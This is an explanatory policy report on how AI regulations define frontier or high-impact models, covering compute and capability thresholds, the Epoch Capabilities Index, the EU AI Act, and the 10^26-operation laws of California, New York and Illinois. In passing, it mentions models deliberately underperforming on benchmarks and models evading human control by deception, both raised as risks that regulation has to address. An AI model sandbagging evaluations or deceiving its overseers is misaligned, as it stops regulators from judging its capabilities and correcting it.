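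Kumar and Manning think the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. Both seem possible. In cyber security, defenders with newer models may be able to find and repair the weaknesses that an older model can exploit, so the older model becomes less dangerous as the frontier advances. But instructions for making a pathogen don't become less useful because a better model exists. A moving threshold therefore suits the cyber risk much better than the pathogen risk.

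#### Adding a test that does not move

A rule can combine a relative test with a fixed one by covering any model that is near the frontier or has a specified dangerous capability. A model with such a capability then stays covered after newer models overtake it. But the number of covered models will grow again as more developers build models that meet the fixed test.

The Seoul commitments contain something like this, arranged differently. The moving definition determines which models they cover, and each company then sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. These thresholds need not rise with the frontier. But they apply only to models that meet the moving definition, so the combination doesn't answer the objection.

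The British government's document of February 2024 proposed "dynamic thresholds" based on training compute and on tests of capability in certain risk areas. These thresholds could change quickly in response to advances in AI. They could fall if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, so they would not necessarily rise with the best model. The document did not settle who would make each change.

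### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A threshold that compares capabilities needs a way to measure them. A single benchmark soon stops being useful for this because the best models score near its maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes it and explains the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

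The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It treats each model as having one overall capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D. The expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level of difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer program estimates C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit the published results. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the results overlap to link them.

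If a = 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a model with C = 4 should score 98.2 per cent on it and a model with C = 6 should score 99.8 per cent, so the test barely separates them. On a harder benchmark with D = 5, the same two models should score about 27 and 73 per cent. Although benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, C has no upper limit, and the scale can extend upwards as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. Without them, the best models would bunch near the maximum on every benchmark, and the method could no longer measure how far apart they were.

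The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the zero point and the size of a unit are matters of choice. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores follow from these two:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − S) / (G − S),

where S and G are the estimated capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those models. A score of 165 does not mean "10 per cent more capable" than 150, just as 22 degrees Celsius is not 10 per cent hotter than 20.

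A margin in ECI points also has no direct equivalent on other scales. *Frontier Lag* converted one of its cut-offs from the ECI to two other indices by keeping it at the same percentile of the papers in its collection. The cut-off became 94.7 points on one index and 5.0 on the other.

The ECI draws on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. It would suit a definition like the summit's, which is about general capability. It is a poor measure of danger, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a weapon. A law that used it would also give Epoch some influence over who had legal duties. The program estimates everything together, so new benchmark results can slightly change an old model's score.

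### Three thresholds on one scale

Four OpenAI models show how the type of threshold affects which models count. On Epoch's scale, o1 (December 2024) scores about 143, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 scores about 159 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The cut-offs in the table are illustrative and have no legal standing.

| Model | ECI | Fixed: 140 or more | Moving: within 10 points of the best, September 2026 | Band: 140 to 160 |
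|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 143 | in | out | in |
| GPT-5 | 150 | in | out | in |
| GPT-5.5 | about 159 | in | in | in |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | in | in | out |

The fixed threshold still covers all four. It will also cover every later model that reaches 140, including small and cheap ones, until someone changes the number.

Under the moving threshold, o1 qualifies in December 2024 as the best of the group. If only these four models count, GPT-5's release raises the threshold to 140, and o1 still qualifies by about 3 points. GPT-5.5 raises it to about 149, which disqualifies o1 and leaves GPT-5 qualifying by a single point. Astra raises it to 157, which disqualifies GPT-5 too, although neither o1 nor GPT-5 has changed. Under the strictest reading of the summit definition, which allows no margin, only Astra would qualify.

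The band excludes the strongest model instead. This can happen by accident when a regulator sorts models into levels with different duties. If the top level is "140 to 160" because no model scored above 160 when the regulator set the levels, a model that scores 167 falls outside every level and has no duties. Defining the top level as "140 or more" avoids the problem.

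## The European Union: from "very capable" to "high-impact capabilities"

The European Union's AI Act puts a comparison much like the summit's into binding law and pairs it with a fixed amount of training compute. Three institutions had to agree on the text: the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces these rules; the elected European Parliament; and the Council, where member states' governments vote.

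The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It set strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters, and it had no obvious place for a model that could underlie thousands of products. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned of this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The Council's position of late 2022 placed some obligations on providers of general-purpose systems, and Parliament's position of June 2023 placed obligations on providers of foundation models. Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, judged Parliament's requirements too vague and weak for the most capable models, and noted complaints that parts of them would be too burdensome for smaller providers. A separate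 tier for the strongest models offered a way to address both problems.

### A tier for "very capable" models

In early October 2023, the Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution" during the negotiations, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Two weeks later, Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, sent the other governments a detailed version in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

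Under this plan, every provider of a foundation model would have to document and evaluate it. Providers of "very capable foundation models" and of general-purpose systems with very many users (the note's suggested threshold is 10,000 registered businesses or 45 million registered end users) would have heavier duties. Before releasing a very capable model, a provider would have to let approved outsiders search it for weaknesses and would need a system for assessing and reducing risk. Independent auditors or researchers would check compliance after release.

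The presidency defined very capable models as those with abilities that go beyond "the current state-of-the-art" and might not yet be fully understood. Taken literally, this threshold excludes every existing model, because the best one is the state of the art. "Current" is also as ambiguous as "today's" in the summit definition. If it moved with time, a model would qualify when it set a record and could stop qualifying once people treated it as the new state of the art.

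In practice the presidency relied on training compute. It wanted a FLOP threshold matched to the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would fit the models available when it took effect, but it didn't give a number. A model that reached the threshold would count as very capable unless its provider showed otherwise. In exceptional cases, a new AI Office could add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from scientists. The presidency also suggested two other measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. Counting applications measures how much depends on a model rather than how capable it is.

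Google (2023) replied that the Act should state only the objective. Voluntary codes or similar forums would settle the rest, including the evaluations that determine which models are in scope. Companies that help to write such codes would then influence the threshold, much as they would under Microsoft's licensing plan.

### Bas's threshold of 10^24 FLOP

Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group on global catastrophic risks, suggests a number where the presidency had left it out. He suggests starting at 10^24 FLOP, which Epoch AI estimated that about ten models had exceeded. His table lists nine of them, from seven developers. GPT-4 has the highest figure, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, followed by Google's PaLM 2 at 7.3 × 10^24 and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24. The other six, which include GPT-3.5, Falcon 180B and Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan, lie between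 1.0 and 2.8 × 10^24. Only GPT-4 would have exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the Act eventually adopted.

Bas also considered 10^23. It would have added about twenty models, including the open-source BLOOM, whose makers could probably not have afforded the duties.

A developer or an auditor can estimate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

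where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually 30 to 40 per cent by Bas's figures. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor can compare the result with the developer's budget, its logs and the size of the model.

Bas wanted the Commission to update the threshold periodically, partly because better algorithms are a reason to lower it. He cites estimates that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves every 5 to 13 months. After two years, a developer could therefore match the results of an old 10^24 FLOP run with between 3.6 × 10^22 and 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That range is wide enough to make any automatic adjustment contentious. There is also a reason to raise the threshold, since regulators can give less attention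 to models that have fallen behind the state of the art as people learn to manage their risks.

He also counts cheaper hardware as a reason to lower the threshold, with computing speed per dollar doubling every two to three years. This is less convincing, because cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^24 FLOP but don't make a model trained with that much compute any more capable. The larger number of developers may justify a lower threshold if the worry is how many people can build a dangerous model, but it favors a higher one if the worry is the burden on small developers.

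Updating the compute threshold can't fix all its problems, because some abilities correlate poorly with training compute and a few get worse as models grow. Bas therefore also considered benchmarks. He thought they gave the most accurate picture of a model but advised against adopting them yet, because models soon reach the top scores and developers could train a model to do badly on purpose. He still recommended giving the regulator the power to add them later.

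His proposed definition therefore contains no number. A very capable foundation model has "a wide range of high capabilities resulting from a resource-intensive training process", and the Commission sets the benchmarks and thresholds that define these terms. The law would not go out of date when the technology changed, but no one could tell which models it covered until the Commission acted. The definition has no ceiling, but it might miss a highly capable model that someone produced with few resources, for instance by training it on a stronger model's outputs.

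### Why the words changed

The presidency dropped "very capable" within weeks, and by early November 2023 its drafts put the stricter duties on "high-impact" foundation models, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reported. Some member states, including France and Germany, still opposed having tiers at all, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a paper in which the two countries and Italy asked for codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described the talks as stalled. The negotiators reached a deal later that month and kept a stricter tier.

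None of these accounts explains the change from "very capable" to "high-impact", but the adopted text suggests a reason. "Impact" connects the tier with harm to society, which suits a law built around risk, and it can cover a model that matters because of how many people use it. The final definition also corrects the flaw in the presidency's wording, because a model now only has to match the most advanced ones. "General-purpose AI model" replaced "foundation model" as well.

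The new name can mislead because the legal test for "high-impact capabilities" compares a model's capabilities with those of the best models and does not measure its impact. A model that nobody uses can therefore meet the test, and popularity alone does not qualify a mediocre model.

### How the Act classifies a model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a rough test of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The compute figure is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

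The stricter class consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". As in the summit definition, "or exceed" means there is no ceiling. "Recorded" seems to limit the comparison to measured results, in which case a secret model with no known results would not raise the threshold.

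This alone would leave developers guessing, so Article 51 adds a presumption. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law treats a model as having high-impact capabilities, until someone shows otherwise, if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative and includes initial training, the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory preamble. A provider that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the first training run and 3 × 10^24 on later improvements has therefore exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines treat such stages as the development of a single model, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by giving each version a new name.

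Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to keep checking afterwards if the estimate is below the threshold. A notification can therefore arrive months before anyone can test the finished model.

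Providers in this class must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. Providers that publish a model under an open licence have the same duties.

#### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which, as listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The recital also lists autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and end users. The presidency had a separate tier for widely used systems,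 but here the number of users is one consideration among several.

The Act assigns no weights to the criteria. This gives the Commission flexibility in unusual cases, but a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can request reassessment no earlier than six months after designation and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

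### When the number and the definition disagree

The moving definition and the fixed number will often lead to the same result. The table shows what happens when they don't, under the Commission's interpretation of the Act. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

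| Training compute | Model matches the most advanced models | Model falls short of them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | In the stricter class, and the provider must notify | Presumed to be in the class, but the provider can contest this |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | In the class by definition, but compute triggers no notification | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |

A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, even if the model is well behind the leading ones. It can argue at the same time that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and advises adding details of the model's design and data. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument would be harder to make at 10^26 FLOP. The duties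 apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company, which must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Article 52 also allows a provider to argue that a model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities, because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission does not accept safeguards as such a characteristic. A model stays in the class even if its provider filters dangerous requests, since the Act requires providers to reduce risk anyway. The same presumably applies to restricting access. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to its Claude Mythos model as the kind of measure the Act's guidance on reducing risk recommends. On the Commission's reading, that measure would help Anthropic comply with the Act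 but would not remove the model from the class. This is stricter than the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, for whom better defences in society could take a model out of the category.

The opposite mismatch is harder to detect. A small model trained on a stronger one's outputs might match the leaders after only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would then meet the definition of the stricter class. Article 52 appears to require notification too, since it refers to having high-impact capabilities and doesn't mention compute. But the guidelines state that, until the Commission adopts further criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify, with a separate test for companies that modify someone else's high-impact model. The provider could therefore have duties that no regulator knows about, and the Commission would depend on outside researchers, the scientific panel or its own monitoring to find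 the model.

### Models that other models overtake

The threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. In its guidelines, the European Commission states that it does not regard the threshold as "a fixed level of capabilities". A purely relative rule would stop covering older models as new ones came out, which was the main weakness of the summit definition.

The fixed number largely prevents this for models already in the class. A provider presents its arguments with the notification, and the Commission judges whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Article 52 gives providers a right to later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. There is no equivalent procedure for removing a model that entered through the presumption once other models have surpassed it, and its provider must manage its risks for as long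 as it is on the market.

Two equally capable models could carry different duties because their companies notified the Commission at different times. Suppose both models were trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. One company notified in autumn 2025, when its model was among the best, and the other notifies at the end of 2026. The second company can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, and may succeed, but the first has no such opportunity.

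Designation may not solve this. The Commission would have to find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and if the standard for those has risen, the standard for equivalence has presumably risen too. A finding based on the number of users would be easier to defend, but a model that can help with a biological weapon is dangerous even with few users.

### Identifying high-impact capabilities by testing

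Training compute was intended as only one measure of high-impact capabilities. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and the recital describes the FLOP figure as an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement. As of July 2025, the Commission had not yet specified these tools.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, does part of the preparation. It set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on which models are general-purpose and which of those carry systemic risk. It has also published outside studies on how to classify models. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of these studies, deals with reach, which belongs to the "impact" side of the Act. The number of people a model reaches does not help to decide whether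 its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

A test for high-impact capabilities has to specify which models set the standard, on which tasks, and how close a model must come to match them, since the definition doesn't. It also has to use tasks that remain difficult for the leading models. Benchmarks have a maximum score, even though the definition has no ceiling. Once the leading models score near that maximum, further improvement barely changes their scores, and the law's moving threshold becomes fixed without anyone deciding to fix it.

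Using benchmarks rather than compute also gives a provider a reason to want low scores, since they help it contest its classification. Bas's concern about models that do badly on purpose therefore applies here. The Commission would need to run its own tests as well as read the provider's, and since August 2026 it has had the power to request access to models for that purpose.

### Will the Commission change 10^25?

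The Commission can amend the number by delegated act, an EU rule that it writes itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 says that it "shall" do so when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". In the guidelines, the Commission describes itself as "empowered" to adjust the thresholds, which sounds more optional.

Keeping the threshold in line with the state of the art could mean raising or lowering it. The largest training runs have grown, which is a reason to raise it if the class is to contain only the most advanced models. But better algorithms let developers match those models with less compute, so there is also a case for lowering it. Article 51 lists algorithms and hardware efficiency as grounds for an amendment, without specifying whether either should move the threshold up or down.

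The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25 in the version of 27 July. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one. The same figure was central to a separate dispute in the United States that year.

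The definition can still work if the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed, because a provider can show that its model is behind the frontier. But each case takes work from both the provider and the regulator. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, and if most of them are far from the frontier, the "exceptional" procedure in Article 52 would become routine. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

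Raising the threshold would reduce that work. It would also remove the presumption from efficient models just below the new threshold, some of which might match the most advanced models, and the Commission would then have to find those models itself. A higher threshold combined with a good capability test would suit the Act best, but the test has to be in place before the threshold is raised.

### Notifications and enforcement since August 2026

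It is unclear how many models have met the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither that list nor an official count of notifications appears to be public, so outsiders can't check whether the presumption applies to the right models or how often providers have contested it.

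The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers and on a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an official had said some smaller providers were forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information.

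Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, technical discussions remain the "first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where discussions aren't enough.

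In the first known action of the new period, the Commission asked companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures in late August 2026. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, as reported in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name them. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Nor can the number of notified models be inferred from the number of companies, since one company may have several models in the class or none.

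Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The strongest models of 2024, which the Spanish presidency had in mind when it proposed a compute threshold, are therefore among the last that must meet the rules.

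## The training-compute line in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that defines "frontier model" by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In the EU, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, but in these states compute alone determines whether a foundation model qualifies. A developer can't avoid the classification by showing that its model is mediocre, and an excellent model trained with less compute doesn't qualify.

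### The federal order of 2023

The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" in two ways, which the Institute for Law & AI compares in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

The order's main definition described what a model could do. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. They also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition.

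Under the order, companies that developed these models had to report to the government, and the Department of Commerce had to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department set them, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The interim rule applied regardless of how dangerous a model was. It would cover a harmless chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 that could help with nerve gas. As in *Frontier AI Regulation*, 10^26 was chosen at least partly because it exceeded the compute used to train existing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already begun to use its figure.

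### California's vetoed bill

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 applied to "covered models". In an early draft, a model qualified if it met either a threshold of 10^26 training operations or a performance test tied to models of 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required both the 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million.

Replacing an "or" with an "and" reversed the effect of the second test. The performance test would have brought in more models as algorithms improved, while the cost test would have let more models out as computing became cheaper. If p(t) is the price of one operation in dollars at time t, a model with training compute C had to satisfy

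C > 10^26 and C × p(t) > 10^8.

When 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, a model that meets one condition also meets the other. If the price then falls to a quarter of that, a model needs more than 4 × 10^26 operations to qualify. The fixed dollar amount therefore sets a compute threshold that changes with the price of computing, not with the best models.

From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute number by regulation, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure.

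Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto statement called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), and led to the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California's next bill kept the 10^26 training-compute threshold but required far less of developers.

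### One definition in three statutes

That bill, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces unofficially, defines a foundation model as one trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

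New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different definition, with a cost test like SB 1047's. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amended text, in a bill published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions of both terms. Illinois's SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also copies them.

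| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $500 million |
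| First report that can recommend a change | by 1 January 2027 | 2028 | by 1 January 2029 |

The definition has no ceiling, so a model trained with 10^30 operations would still be a frontier model. A model can also be years behind the best and still qualify, so the word "frontier" does not have its ordinary meaning in these laws.

None of the three states adopted the federal order's lower threshold for biological data. A model trained only on DNA sequences may not be a foundation model under these laws, because its training data are narrow and its output is specialized. If so, it would not be a frontier model, however much compute was used to train it.

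The definition includes "integer" because computers can also train models with whole-number arithmetic. Without the word, a developer could argue that integer operations don't count. The laws don't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a more precise 32-bit one.

### A model that crosses the threshold late

All three laws count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. This can decide whether a model is covered. Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. The usual approximation gives

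6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4 per cent below the threshold. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning: the model generates many answers to problems, and further training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. If this stage takes 5 per cent as much compute as the first, or 4.8 × 10^24 operations, the total is about 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is now a frontier model.

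The number of tokens the second stage can use depends on how the developer counts its computing. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For this model, that makes 3.2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the extra 5 per cent covers about 1.5 trillion tokens. If only the training counted, it would cover 2 trillion. "Computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include the generation, but the laws are unclear on this. They also don't mention artificial data that a developer generates for the original run, which the EU explicitly counts. Because the laws provide that the total "shall include" the listed stages, a regulator could argue that the list is not exhaustive.

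California and New York also consider a developer's plans, treating a company as a frontier developer once it has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. If the developer in the example planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it had duties from the start of the first run. If it released the model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and decided on the reinforcement learning later, it would need no report for the first release but would presumably need one for the improved version.

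The approximation can easily be wrong by more than 4 per cent, so a company this close to the threshold shouldn't rely on it. It can also be misleading for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If the model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, the original run takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

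### Models built from other models

Developers often start from a model someone else trained. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Substantial retraining is a harder case. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a second company can take a published model past 10^26 operations even though neither company uses that much alone. The result is arguably a frontier model, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Neither company would be a frontier developer, so nobody would have duties for the model. The Illinois definition doesn't refer to the person's own use in the same way, so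 the second company's position there is less clear.

SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem. If a company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model, the result would also have been a covered model. The three later laws have no such rule.

The laws also have no rule for models distilled from a larger one. Training a distilled model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 per cent of the threshold. On the natural reading of the laws, the larger model's training compute doesn't count, because the developer has trained a new model rather than modified the old one. If the developer instead removes parameters from the larger model and retrains the rest, the original run probably does count, even though the two small models may perform equally well.

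New York's original Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At SB 1047's rate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the small model above would cost $6 million and qualify. The Act, however, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so it would have covered a leading company's small models but not those of a start-up that copied a leader's abilities cheaply. The amendment removed the distillation clause, so the Act now covers neither.

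### What the $500 million test adds

The compute threshold determines which models the laws cover, and a revenue threshold determines how much their developers must do. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large.

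Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

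At this second stage, large developers have to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They choose these thresholds themselves and have to apply them only to models that have already passed 10^26 operations.

Revenue shows who can afford compliance but has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet could train one of the world's strongest models and have only the lighter duties, while a supermarket chain that trained an unremarkable model above the threshold would have all of them. New York's original test, based on compute spending, came closer to the activity the law is about, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced it.

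The revenue test limits the burden as more models pass the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 at only a handful in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of the later models may come from smaller companies, which would have only the lighter duties. The test does not address dangerous models below 10^26, one of the issues in the 2026 dispute over where to set the threshold.

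### Who can change the number

In all three states, changing the threshold takes a new statute. California has the most developed process for prompting one. Its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to an official list of the department's required reports. The report goes to the legislature, which does not have to act on it.

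Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change these definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final version provides only for the recommendations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" and the yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", the gradual extension of the law to more developers. This description somewhat overstates the law's flexibility, since the definition changes only if legislators vote to change it.

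The department must also weigh competing instructions. It must aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. It must also take similar thresholds in federal law and international standards into account, and align with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is a simple measure that developers can apply before training, when capability tests are of little use, so the department has reasons to keep it even if it proposes a different number.

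The legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It knew that the threshold might become too high to capture dangerous models, and left that problem to a later legislature.

New York and Illinois have no separate review of the definitions. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and must include any recommended updates to the law. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will do the same from 2029. Another Illinois bill, SB 3312, would have required a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates, but it stalled in the Senate in May 2026. Each legislature acts separately, so a change in California would leave the old number in place in the other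 two states.

New York's office can also make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It could perhaps use this power to clarify how developers should count the compute for reinforcement learning. Replacing 10^26 with another number would be much harder to defend, because an agency's definition generally can't override one in a statute, as *Legal Considerations* explains.

### Statute or agency rule

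*Legal Considerations* describes a trade-off between statutes and agency rules. A statute takes more time and political effort, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency can draw on experts and change its rules more easily. The paper suggests that a legislature can combine the two by putting a general definition in the statute and letting an agency supply and update the details. The final version of SB 1047 did this for the compute number. The three enacted laws put the number in the statute, which gives developers certainty but makes updates slower.

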